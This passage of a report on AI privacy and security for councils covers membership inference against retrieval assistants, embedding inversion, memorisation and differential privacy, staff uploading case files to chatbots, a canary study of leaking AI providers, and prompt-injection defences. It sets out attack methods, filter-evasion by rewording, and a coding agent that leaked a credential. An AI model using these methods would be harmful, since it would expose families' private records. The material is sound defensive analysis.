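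An attacker who can tamper with the model's fine-tuning can extract data more easily. Tran and colleagues describe an attack in which a trigger phrase, planted during fine-tuning, makes the assistant disclose specific retrieved documents, with success rates of up to 94%. A dishonest supplier might have the access this requires, but a resident does not.

### Testing whether a document is present

Membership inference means working out whether a particular document is in an index, or whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive even if none of the contents leak. Confirming that a family has a child protection file reveals that somebody worried about the children. If the file followed the family when they moved, a violent former partner with a copy of an old assessment could also find out which council now holds it, which would narrow the search for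 them to one area.

An assistant can reveal that a record exists by refusing a request for it, as Copilot did in the Project Bunny test. It is safer to give the same reply whether the record does not exist or the user is not allowed to see it.

Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, tested a more systematic method. The attacker must already hold a copy of the document. A model writes five questions that cover its beginning, middle and end, and the attacker sends each to the assistant with a short summary of the document, which helps the search to find it. Another model then checks whether the document supports any of the claims in each answer. The score is:

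score = (number of answers with a supported claim − number of "I don't know" answers) / 5

If the score is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the document is in the index.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the attack on four models and three collections of scientific and medical papers, each with 1,000 documents in the index and 1,000 left out. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack identified between 30.6% and 90.6% of the indexed documents. Council letters may be harder to tell apart than scientific papers, because many follow a template. The attack needs only the assistant's answers, so a resident who held the right document could try it on any chatbot that searched case files. Cost would not stop them, since an earlier attack needed 30 questions per document and cost less than $0.02, according to *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*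 (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025).

These questions are hard to detect because they look normal. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, noticed that each one tends to resemble one document far more than any other. Their defence, Mirabel, looks for this pattern and hides that document. It worked against the attacks they tried, but in Nguyen and colleagues' tests it also flagged up to 88.1% of harmless questions. GPT-4, used as a detector, caught only about 6% of the attack's questions. Mirabel's false alarms would be a serious problem for a council, where officers routinely ask about one tenant or one child.

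### A good test that is usually wrong

A common summary of how well a membership test works is the attacker's advantage:

Advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of documents in the index that the test correctly reports as present. The false positive rate is the share of absent documents that it wrongly reports as present. Random guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1.

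Advantage does not reflect how rare a file is. Suppose an attacker has a candidate document for each of 10,000 families, 50 of which have a child protection file. These numbers are invented, but the rates in the table are the best that Nguyen and colleagues achieved at two threshold settings.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 5% |
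| Advantage | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Families with a file, correctly identified | 45 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Families without a file, wrongly identified | about 100 of 9,950 | about 498 of 9,950 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 31% | 9% |

More than two-thirds of the positive results are wrong even with the strict threshold, and 91% are wrong with the loose threshold, although it has the higher advantage. This is a good reason to judge such attacks by their true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, as *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends. The errors can also do harm, since a landlord who screened tenants this way would wrongly suspect about 100 families.

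The arithmetic is much less reassuring for a family that someone is already looking for. If π is the chance, before the test, that the file is there, the chance after a positive result is:

P(present | positive) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table uses π = 0.5%. A former partner who has narrowed the search to two councils might start from π = 50%, and a positive result at the strict threshold would raise the probability to about 99%.

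### Rebuilding text from embeddings

Organisations sometimes assume that embeddings are safe to store because they are only numbers. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested this assumption with a method called vec2text. One model guesses the text behind an embedding. The attacker then embeds the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the guess, up to five times.

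For one of OpenAI's embedding models, this method rebuilt 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capital letters and spacing. The rate was 24.5% for general prompts and 14.4% for Wikipedia passages. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long. The health prompts were questions and requests about health, not patient records, and many probably used stock phrases that are easy to guess. The researchers did not measure how often names or numbers were recovered correctly, which would matter most in a case file.

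*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) tested its method on Enron emails, which are closer to office records. The method recovered sensitive information from more than 80% of the emails tested, whichever embedding model was used, and does not need a new inversion model for each embedding model. According to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), adding random noise to embeddings offers limited protection, because search suffers if more than a little is added.

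A resident using a chatbot never receives the embeddings, so only someone who has stolen the database or works for the company that hosts it can attempt this attack. They must also be able to use the same embedding model. A council should still protect embeddings as carefully as the documents they were made from, and delete both together.

### What a fine-tuned model memorises

A model has memorised a piece of training text if it can later reproduce that text. Repeating the text in the training data makes this much more likely. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models and repeated each one between 1 and 50 times. They then gave each model the words that came before the address or number and asked it to fill the gap.

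With no privacy protection, Llama 3.2 reproduced 16.4% of the values that had appeared five times and 64.4% of those that had appeared ten times. Gemma 3 reproduced almost none until 20 appearances, but 61.7% of those that had appeared 50 times. The researchers separately followed the same 50 values through repeated training of Gemma 2, which reproduced none after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten. A foster carer's phone number could easily appear in ten contact notes, and removing duplicate documents would not help if the notes were otherwise different.

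This attack needs only the model's answers, but the attacker must know the text around the missing value, which would be easier if the record were a standard form. The experiment also favoured the attacker, because part of the fine-tuning taught the models to pick out personal data. All four models had only about 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Recovering personal details is harder when the attacker knows only a name. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and legal conversations to which they had added invented personal details. In the medical set, the top 50 guesses from their best method included the person's city 15.7% of the time and the date of birth 0.2% of the time. The method succeeded more often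 when the attacker also knew something about the person's circumstances, as a relative or former partner would. It needs the model's probability for each possible next token, which a council chatbot would not normally show to a resident.

Fine-tuning can increase or reduce the leakage of personal data. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning increased the leakage of every type of personal data in synthetic documents, but the results for real-world data were mixed. Some models became less likely to reveal dates and postal codes, while names remained a risk.

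### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record, whatever attack someone uses. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one record. For every set S of models that the training could produce:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Including the record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its value without the record, plus a small allowance δ. D and D′ are interchangeable, so the same limit applies to leaving the record out. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The multiplier e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 7.4 when ε is 2, and 148 when ε is 5.

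The guarantee also restricts membership inference. If S is the set of models that would lead an attacker to conclude that the record was in the training data, the two probabilities are the attacker's true and false positive rates:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε at 2 and a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of the records that were present. With ε at 5, the calculated limit is 148%, which is no restriction because the attacker cannot identify more than 100% of the records.

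Developers usually get this guarantee by capping how much each example can change the parameters in one step and adding random noise. The cap alone is unreliable. In Noor and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of values Llama reproduced from 94.7% to 38.7% when the values had appeared 20 times, but Llama reproduced every value that had appeared 50 times. When noise was added as well, with ε at 5, none of 9,600 attempts on the four models succeeded. Protection against these attacks was therefore much stronger than the formal guarantee, though a stronger attack might succeed.

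The differential privacy guarantee covers one record at a time. If each contact note counts as a record and a carer's phone number appears in ten of them, the ε that applies to the phone number can be ten times as large. To avoid this, a council would have to treat everything about a family as a single record, which requires more noise for the same ε.

Noise also makes models less accurate. In one of Noor and colleagues' tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another, differential privacy cut Llama's accuracy from 78.8% to 47.4% and Gemma 2's from 86.5% to 73.8%. Noise can also lead a model to make more false statements, and for a council, invented facts about a family may be as harmful as leaked ones. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on Wikipedia articles that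 included recent AI topics it had never seen, then checked the claims in the articles it wrote on those topics. On average, 37.7% of claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε at 16 and 31.6% with ε at 8, the stricter setting. GPT-J scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at the stricter setting produced no measurable gain on those topics.

Google trained an entire model this way, with ε no higher than 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its report, *VaultGemma* (2025), found no memorisation in a test of about a million training samples, but found the model only about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Private training of the original model does not protect records that a council adds later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, it reproduced 45.8% of the values that had appeared 50 times.

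### Deleting a person from a model

An administrator can delete a record from an index by removing the passage and its embedding. A model has no separate entry to remove, because training on one record slightly changes a great many parameters, and thousands of other records change the same ones. As a result, nobody can look up which parameters hold a particular detail, such as a foster carer's address.

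The dependable way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model without it. This may be practical for a fine-tuned model. Noor and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters. A council using LoRA could discard these parameters and train new ones, but only if it had kept the training records of every other family.

Other remedies are weaker. Instructing a model not to mention someone leaves its parameters unchanged. Further training does not reliably help either. The *VaultGemma* report notes that private fine-tuning does not erase what a model has already memorised. It is also hard to confirm that a deletion has worked. Noor and colleagues tested whether three standard statistical measures of memorisation could predict which values an attacker could extract. The measures scored between 0.54 and 0.69, where 0.5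 is chance and 1 is perfect. A failed attempt to extract a phone number is also weak evidence of deletion, because a different question might succeed.

Councils have to correct records as well as delete them, which is a strong reason to keep case files out of training data. If a parent shows that an allegation on file is false, the team can replace the passage in the index the same day. A model fine-tuned on the old notes could keep repeating the allegation until someone retrained it.

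## Council records entered into outside AI services

Keeping case files out of training data is of little use if officers paste them into a public chatbot. Access lists don't prevent this because the officers are entitled to open the files, and it can happen without an attacker planting malicious instructions. Most staff mean no harm. Security Management's *AI waarschuwt voor datalekken bij gebruik AI chatbot* reports that the Dutch data protection authority sees many people using assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot at work, for example to answer customers' questions or summarise large files.

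### What happens to a pasted case file

Suppose a children's services social worker has to cut a 60-page case history to two pages by the morning, and pastes it into a free chatbot through a personal account. The browser encrypts the text in transit, but the supplier has to decrypt it before the model can process it. A company that has no contract with the council now holds the family's history. According to Security Management, the Dutch authority warns that entering personal data can in itself give the chatbot company unauthorised access to it. A breach may therefore have happened before anyone misuses the text.

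The supplier may store the text and use it for its own purposes, as *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) warns employers. It may also send the text to other companies, such as one that runs the model on its behalf. People may read it too. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. OpenAI's contractors do not see usernames, and the conversations first go through a filter meant to remove personal details, but OpenAI acknowledges that some get through. Its own description of the filter says that it can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. Case histories are full of these. For example, everyone in a village would know who "the aunt who runs the post office" is, even though the phrase doesn't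 include her name.

A personal account adds another risk because it keeps the chat history. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy passwords and logged-in browser sessions from an infected computer. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* shows ChatGPT session data taken from a computer after its owner downloaded a doctored video game, and a criminal tool for picking out sessions for AI services. A social worker's family computer could be infected in the same way. The council could not close the account or even know it existed, and the worker would keep it after leaving the job.

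A worker can delete the conversation from the screen, but copies may remain in the supplier's logs or with its reviewers or subcontractors. If the supplier has trained a model on the text, the model may also have memorised parts of it.

### What a contract has to settle

A contracted assistant inside the council's own cloud account still sends text to computers the council does not own. But the council decides who has an account and can close it when someone leaves, and the supplier has obligations to the council. The extent of those obligations depends on five contract terms.

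| Term | What the contract should settle | What a vague promise may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | A separate time limit for prompts, answers, uploaded files, stored memories and logs | Security logs, or samples kept for testing |
| Training use | Whether anyone may train any model on the text, and whether people may read it | Models other than the "public" one |
| Location | Where the supplier stores the text, where the model processes it, and where support staff can see it from | Processing abroad of text stored in the UK |
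| Subcontractors | A list of every company that handles the text, notice of changes, and the same duties for each | The company that actually runs the model |
| Deletion | A deadline that covers backups and subcontractors, with written confirmation | Copies that the user cannot see |

A supplier that promises not to train on council records and to store them in the UK could still keep them for years and place no limit on who reads them there.

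The longer a supplier keeps prompts, the more one break-in can expose. If officers send 200 prompts a day and the supplier keeps each for 30 days, an intruder with access for one day could take that day's 200 prompts and the 6,000 already in storage. If the supplier stored nothing, the intruder could take only the 200. Suppliers use the term Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for not routinely storing prompts and answers after processing them.

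### Eindhoven's sample check

In autumn 2025, the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven found through a sample check of its outgoing internet traffic that employees had put files containing personal data, including youth care documents and CVs, into public AI tools. The municipality reported a breach to the Dutch data protection authority on 23 October 2025 and banned the use of public AI sites.

Westhoeve, writing for a Dutch law firm, attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience, and notes that both residents' and colleagues' data left the organisation. Eindhoven could establish that documents had been sent, but the scope and impact were unclear, as is to be expected when uploads are discovered by checking outgoing traffic. Such a check covers only the period for which the council has traffic records, and it misses anything staff typed into their own phones. It also can't show what the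 AI company did with a file after receiving it.

Gemeente Eindhoven (2025) published privacy rules in its official gazette on 26 September, within the same month as the uploads. The rules define staff to include agency workers and interns, and make an internal data protection officer responsible for supervising compliance. Publishing them evidently did not stop some employees from uploading documents to outside AI services.

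Computable describes earlier reports to the Dutch authority involving medical data and, at a telecoms company, a file of customers' addresses that an employee had entered into a chatbot. Staff often did this on their own initiative and against their employer's rules. Eindhoven stands out because it looked for such breaches. A council may have reported none because its staff are careful or because it has never checked its traffic.

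### Two million prompts with bait in them

Customers usually cannot see what happens to a prompt after an AI company receives it. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos investigated this by sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canary tokens, which are planted secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them. The tokens were unique web links and login credentials, including working keys to empty accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, any use of it showed which prompt someone had read.

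Moore published the results for Dragos on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes what happened at each kind of company.

| Kind of company | What happened to the planted text | Was there a break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Three hosting companies that run models for customers | Attackers copied requests and tried the keys | Yes |
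| Sellers on a marketplace for cheap access to models | Sellers recorded prompts, and some tried the passwords | No |
| A router that passes requests to other companies | It sent some traffic to that marketplace without telling customers | No |
| A Chinese AI lab | Its systems opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models | Unknown |
| A large US provider | It kept visiting one link for over two months after a single request to its search service | No sign of one |

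None of the three hosting companies knew about the theft until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). In the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys, and tested some of the keys within hours. The companies were handling real customers' prompts at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those as well.

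Some of the stolen prompts carried a ZDR flag. The attackers also had requests that the hosting company had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that they were copying traffic as it arrived. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". ZDR still stops an intruder from reading last month's prompts, as long as the supplier honours it, but it can't protect a prompt that someone copies on arrival.

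The Chinese lab's systems opened links from about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked as zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection". They also opened links from prompts sent to US companies that resold the lab's models, so choosing an American host did not always help. In one case, somebody posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had planted it in a prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

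Dragos did not name the lab. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, has described one such mechanism in its own service. According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said in a notice that a security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some requests, logged them and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the recorded addresses, and said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

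A supplier's scanner that automatically visits links in prompts could expose more council data than the prompts themselves contain. Officers often share files through links that work for anyone who has them. If a social worker pastes in an email containing such a link, the scanner can follow it and open the whole file, which the worker never meant to send.

Companies that pass prompts between users and AI services can also alter them. Dragos found one seller adding about 1,000 tokens of hidden text to each prompt, according to The Hacker News. The seller's ability to add text matters more to a council than the text's purpose, because a dishonest intermediary could insert instructions the same way, without having to get a hostile email past a filter.

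### How much the bait can prove

A used canary shows that text went somewhere it was not meant to go, but not why. 林 (2026), in *測試逾 200 萬個提示詞 資安業者揭 3 家 AI 推理商遭駭洩漏金鑰*, quotes the Dragos researchers' warning that a company whose logs an intruder is scraping looks exactly like one that sells its logs. The results also don't show what share of all AI traffic leaks, because Dragos did not set out to measure this and did not test a random sample of companies.

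The method probably misses a lot of theft, because a canary raises an alarm only if a thief uses it. If a thief had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of trying each stolen key, the chance of an alarm would be 87% with 200 stolen keys but only 5% with five. A thief looking for details of families might ignore the keys.

Dragos sells security products, so it gains from alarming results, but other companies' actions support its main findings. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, removed three of those companies and withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints, the access points that hosts offer for particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that some of the 125 withdrawals were precautionary and that the research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It also links to notices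 from three suppliers.

One of those notices, Together AI's *Security event* (2026), concerns prompts that customers sent in June and July. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) explains that the company had kept samples of customers' prompts in private online storage for software testing. Its AI coding agent then published a credential for that storage in a public code repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples, including five planted credentials. Together AI says the collection of the samples was authorised. A council's contract could promise the same short retention period for every chat and still fail to cover test samples like these.

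None of this shows that Microsoft's Copilot leaked anything. The greater exposure probably comes through small suppliers of chatbots or transcription tools, which may buy access to a model from a gateway or reseller. Dragos has not named the breached hosts, so a council can't check its suppliers against a list. It has to ask each supplier which companies handle the text, since each of those companies may see the full prompt and answer. Dragos advises dealing directly with a first-tier provider. The anoni.net community reports that Dragos considers this the smallest exposure available, though not zero.

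### Massachusetts buys an approved tool

The US state of Massachusetts has given its staff a licensed chatbot. On 13 February 2026 Governor Maura Healey announced a ChatGPT-based assistant for the executive branch's nearly 40,000 employees, according to MMA, the association of Massachusetts local governments. CommonWealth Beacon's *What it means that a state AI assistant will handle your data* reports that the state has a three-year contract with OpenAI costing roughly $4.3 million a year. That is about $108 a year per employee if all of them use it.

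The security argument for such a purchase is that staff who have a good chatbot at work have little reason to open a free one, so the text they enter goes to a supplier with contractual duties, through an account the state controls. This is plausible, particularly when the approved tool is the same product staff were using at home.

Massachusetts' *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant* page describes the assistant as walled off from outside users and says that it does not train public AI models. Technology Secretary Jason Snyder told CommonWealth Beacon that OpenAI must keep the data in Massachusetts, may not train AI models on it, and may not let other ChatGPT users see it, even in the same office. The state also regularly runs technical reviews to check that these protections work. CBS News' *Massachusetts rolls out ChatGPT AI assistant for 40,000 government employees* reports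 that staff remain responsible for whatever they produce with the tool, under a rule Snyder calls "human at the helm".

The wording of these promises varies. Snyder's version rules out training any AI model, whereas the state's web page rules out training public ones. The contract may well contain the broader promise, but confirming that would require reading its text. A service can also keep data without training on it. The state's *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees* tells staff that ChatGPT's memory feature may retain specific pieces of information from earlier use, and that the state logs basic activity for security and audit. An employee who hears that the assistant does not learn from what they type could easily assume that none of it is kept.

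Snyder also said a leak would be "a public embarrassment" for OpenAI. Embarrassment can deter a company only if somebody notices the leak, and none of the three hosts that Dragos caught had noticed their own leaks. The technical reviews are a better safeguard, but how much better depends on what the reviewers can inspect at OpenAI.

Critics raised doubts before and after the purchase. BINJ's *Massachusetts Government To Procure A Chat-Based AI Assistant* (2025) reported concerns about automating state work with unproven technology. CommonWealth Beacon points out that to be useful, an assistant needs access to the data staff work with, which here includes tax records, medical histories, housing information and benefits documents. The state holds such data on more than seven million residents. Pioneer Institute's *Massachusetts State Government and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) disputes the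 governor's claim that the state was first, since Vermont, New Jersey, Maryland and Utah had already built or bought similar tools. This is relevant to security mainly because those states have longer experience to learn from.

AI other than the approved assistant also handles residents' data. The Shoestring (2026) obtained records indicating that an AI system may be listening when residents phone about food benefits. A spokesperson told the outlet that the assistant's environment is secure and that regularly updated policies govern its use, but securing a staff chatbot does not secure a separate telephone system.

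### Ban, approved tool or both

Neither the Eindhoven case nor the Massachusetts case clearly shows whether the measures stopped staff from using outside AI services. Eindhoven's ban followed a breach, and a later fall in detected uploads would not prove that the ban had worked, because staff might have switched to their own phones. The Massachusetts assurances cover what OpenAI may do with the text and do not show that state employees stopped using other chatbots.

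A written ban is the weakest option. In the cases Computable describes, staff used chatbots despite their employer's rules, usually because it saved time. Blocking chatbot sites on council computers works better, since it also stops people who have never read the policy. However, it doesn't cover personal devices, new sites or AI features inside software the council already allows.

An approved tool has a less obvious cost, which is that it draws in records nobody would have pasted anywhere. Suppose staff want to put 500 confidential documents a month through a chatbot. These numbers are invented. A ban stops 80% of this, so 100 documents still reach public sites. An approved tool attracts 90% of it, so 50 go to public sites and 450 to the contracted supplier. If h is the expected harm from a document on a public site and c the expected harm from one held by the contracted supplier, the approved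 tool is safer when:

50h + 450c < 100h, or c < h/9

The contract has to make each document put through the tool at least nine times safer. If the tool is so convenient that staff put 1,450 documents through it, while the same 50 still go to public sites, each document in the tool has to be 29 times safer. A strong contract might achieve that, but a council should not assume it does just because the tool carries the council's logo.

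A council can reduce the number of confidential documents entered into outside AI services by setting rules for which data staff may enter, as well as which products they may use. The anoni.net community describes two examples. Hong Kong's July 2026 guide tells government staff not to enter classified or personal data into external or public AI platforms. Taiwan's 2023 guidelines forbid central government staff from giving confidential or personal information to generative AI, with an exception for models that run on the government's own premises. Staff may use those models if the information's classification allows it and someone has confirmed that the environment is secure. Under rules like these, staff can still use a public chatbot to improve a press release.

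Such rules are hardest to keep where the work is most sensitive. Snyder told CommonWealth Beacon that a separate workspace for regulated health data was still in development, so agencies that handle such data may have to wait longest for a suitable tool. A social worker without a suitable tool has long files, little time and a public chatbot on their phone. A council could run an open model on its own computers for social workers. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists costs $6,950, according to the anoni.net community, and Dragos thinks most teams should self-host only for their most sensitive work. Child protection would surely count as such work, but the council would have to secure and maintain the machine itself, and hostile text in a letter could still manipulate the model's output.

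Approving a tool does not ensure that people use it properly. The police watchdog's inquiry into a Derbyshire detective's use of Copilot is based on an allegation, so it is not evidence of misuse or of how common misuse is.

Providing an approved tool and blocking the alternatives appears safer than doing either alone. Having an approved tool removes much of the reason to use outside services, and the block stops staff who have not heard of the approved tool or prefer what they used before. The evidence is indirect, but a council could collect better evidence cheaply. It could block uploads to public AI sites everywhere, give the approved tool to half its departments a month before the rest, and compare the number of blocked attempts in each half. The comparison would not require any records to leave the council, but it would miss anything staff did on their phones.

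## Filters, isolation and limits on what an assistant can do

An approved tool with a strong contract still reads whatever outsiders send to the council, so planted instructions can reach it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a 2026 paper, divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic defences make hostile text less likely to deceive the model, while deterministic defences limit what the assistant can do whether or not the model is deceived. In the formula for theft, P(selected) × P(obeyed) × P(sent), a probabilistic defence usually lowers P(obeyed), while a deterministic one is meant to reduce P(sent) to zero.

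### Marking, training and filtering

The assistant's software marks outside text by wrapping each fetched letter or email in a label, and the developer instructs the model to treat anything inside the label as information only. David C notes that Microsoft found marking makes injection harder, and that even simple XML tags (labels in angle brackets) can help. But the model still has to respect the label, and Ye and colleagues showed that a passage's style can affect the model more than its tags do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore treats labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

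*Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes a more unusual kind of marking, in which all outside text is converted into an image before the model processes it. Models are less likely to follow instructions that appear in images. The method leaves the wording unchanged, but it does not protect against attacks that arrive as images. Councils receive many images, including scanned letters, photographed forms and pictures of damp walls.

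To train a model to resist prompt injection, the developer collects examples in which a document contains an instruction that the user never gave, then adjusts the model's parameters until it ignores the instruction and carries on with the user's task. SecAlign, published in 2025, is one such method. A council that buys a commercial assistant can't do this training itself and depends on the developer for it.

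A detection filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that inspects text and blocks or flags anything that resembles an attack. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) combines three layers of defence. The first compares the user's question with known attack patterns and runs a classifier on it. The second gives retrieved passages lower priority than the operator's rules, based on where the passages came from. The third checks the answer before the user sees it. Across 5,080 samples and three models, the three layers together cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single layer cut it to 38.6%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, are old, so the size of the reduction is more informative than the rates themselves.

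The same system wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. If the children's services team received 500 harmless messages a week, that rate would mean 24 false alarms, and one of them could be a school's report of an injury. A filter on that inbox should keep a flagged message away from the assistant but still deliver it to a social worker.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software defence that pauses an agent each time a tool returns outside text. The software replays the agent's next decision several times without carrying anything out, varying the user's request and the outside text. If an agent about to send an email would still send it after the software strips the instructions from the outside text, the user's request probably explains the action. If it would not, the outside text was probably the cause, and the software cleans the text before letting the agent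 continue.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, Zhang and colleagues observed no successful attacks. Agents under attack still completed 76.1% of their tasks on average, and false alarm rates ranged from 2.06% to 5.15%. These results are very good, but the replays need extra calls to the model. The method may also suit some council work badly, because a genuine letter is supposed to change what the assistant does. For example, when a paediatrician asks to bring a meeting forward, the new date comes from outside text, just as an injected instruction would.

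### What a 99% filter lets through

A filter that stops 99% of attacks sounds nearly perfect. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a filter stops 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 69 attempts has a slightly better than even chance of getting through at least once. A filter that stops 99.9% cuts the chance over 100 attempts from 63% to about 10%, but it reaches 63% again after 1,000.

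Real attempts are not independent. Repeating an attack against the same model tends to help less than the formula predicts, as the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 showed, but rewording it can help more. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, wrote five versions of one attack on GPT-4o, which had resisted every openly worded attack in the same study. A version picked at random worked 52% of the time. The chance that at least one of three different versions worked was 96%, while the formula predicts 89% for three independent attempts. Defenders tend to quote an average success rate, but an attacker can keep trying versions and use the best.

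An attacker who studies a particular defence may do even better. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adapted attacks got past 12 recent defences, including the marking of outside text. Wording that gets past a supplier's filter at one council will probably get past it at every other council with the same product.

For these reasons, David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, which an attacker can reword endlessly, and warns organisations about any product claimed to "stop" prompt injection. Filters are still worth having because they catch crude attacks with little effort, but the design should rely more on safeguards that don't involve a model.

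### Limits that hold whatever the model does

These safeguards work when the assistant tries to act. Ordinary software checks each tool request against fixed rules before carrying it out. A persuasive email doesn't affect this check, because the rules depend on who would receive the data, not on the reasons given for sending it.

Read-only access, the simplest limit, lets the assistant open a case file but not change or delete it. Planted text could still distort a summary, but the record itself would stay correct. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks by itself, because fetching a web page looks like reading but can send data out.

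A list of approved destinations stops the assistant from sending anything to an address that is not on it. The addresses must come from the council's own records, never from the message the assistant has just read. The list fails if an approved site forwards requests elsewhere, as Bing did in the attacks on Copilot. A single list would be too crude for a children's services team. The hospital and the child's father may both be proper correspondents, but perhaps only the hospital needs the foster carers' address. The rule has to match each kind of record with its permitted recipients, and someone has to keep it up to date.

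David C also endorses a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This deals with the confused deputy problem directly, since the assistant no longer has any power that the writer lacks. When the model reads text by several people, the strict version of the rule leaves only what all of them may do:

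Privileges = P(officer) ∩ P(author 1) ∩ … ∩ P(author n)

A father can email the team but can't search the case system, so the assistant can't search it either while his email is in the text the model reads. The social worker can get a summary of the email, but can't ask in the same session how it fits with the child's history. If the text also includes a neighbour's anonymous report, the assistant can do almost nothing except summarise. This is very safe, but it removes much of the reason for connecting an assistant to case files.

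A milder version lets the assistant go on reading but takes away its means of sending. Dongol calls this a fence and proved what it achieves. The proof compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same rules but never obeys outside text. A leak means that the attacker can tell two possible values of a secret apart, for example two possible addresses of a foster home, from what the agent sends. The real agent is secure if:

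Leaks(real agent) ⊆ Leaks(reference agent)

Dongol's theorem establishes that, for any plan, prompt injection reveals nothing the task would not have revealed anyway, provided the software withdraws every tool that planted text could trigger by the time the agent first reads outside text, and never gives those tools back. If the software waits until the agent has opened a secret record, planted text can trigger the tools before they are withdrawn. Withdrawing them after the agent reads an outside email but before it opens the record is still too late, because the agent may hold secrets from earlier work. An assistant that disables email only when a filter flags suspicious text doesn't meet the condition.

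A computer has checked the proof, so the remaining doubts are about its assumptions. The main theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call, that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing, and that the agent fixes its plan before reading anything from outside. It does not cover agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, and many office agents probably work this way. It also does not establish that the plan was sensible. If a council told its assistant to send a case summary to anyone who asked, the result would count as secure. Software that refused every request would also count as secure, and Dongol points out that developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

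### Design patterns and CaMeL

A fence stops an assistant from replying to an email it has read. Several designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness by controlling which part of the system reads what. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, all of which aim to stop untrusted text from triggering any consequential action once the agent has read it. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so their patterns restrict an agent to narrower tasks.

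| Pattern | How it works | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
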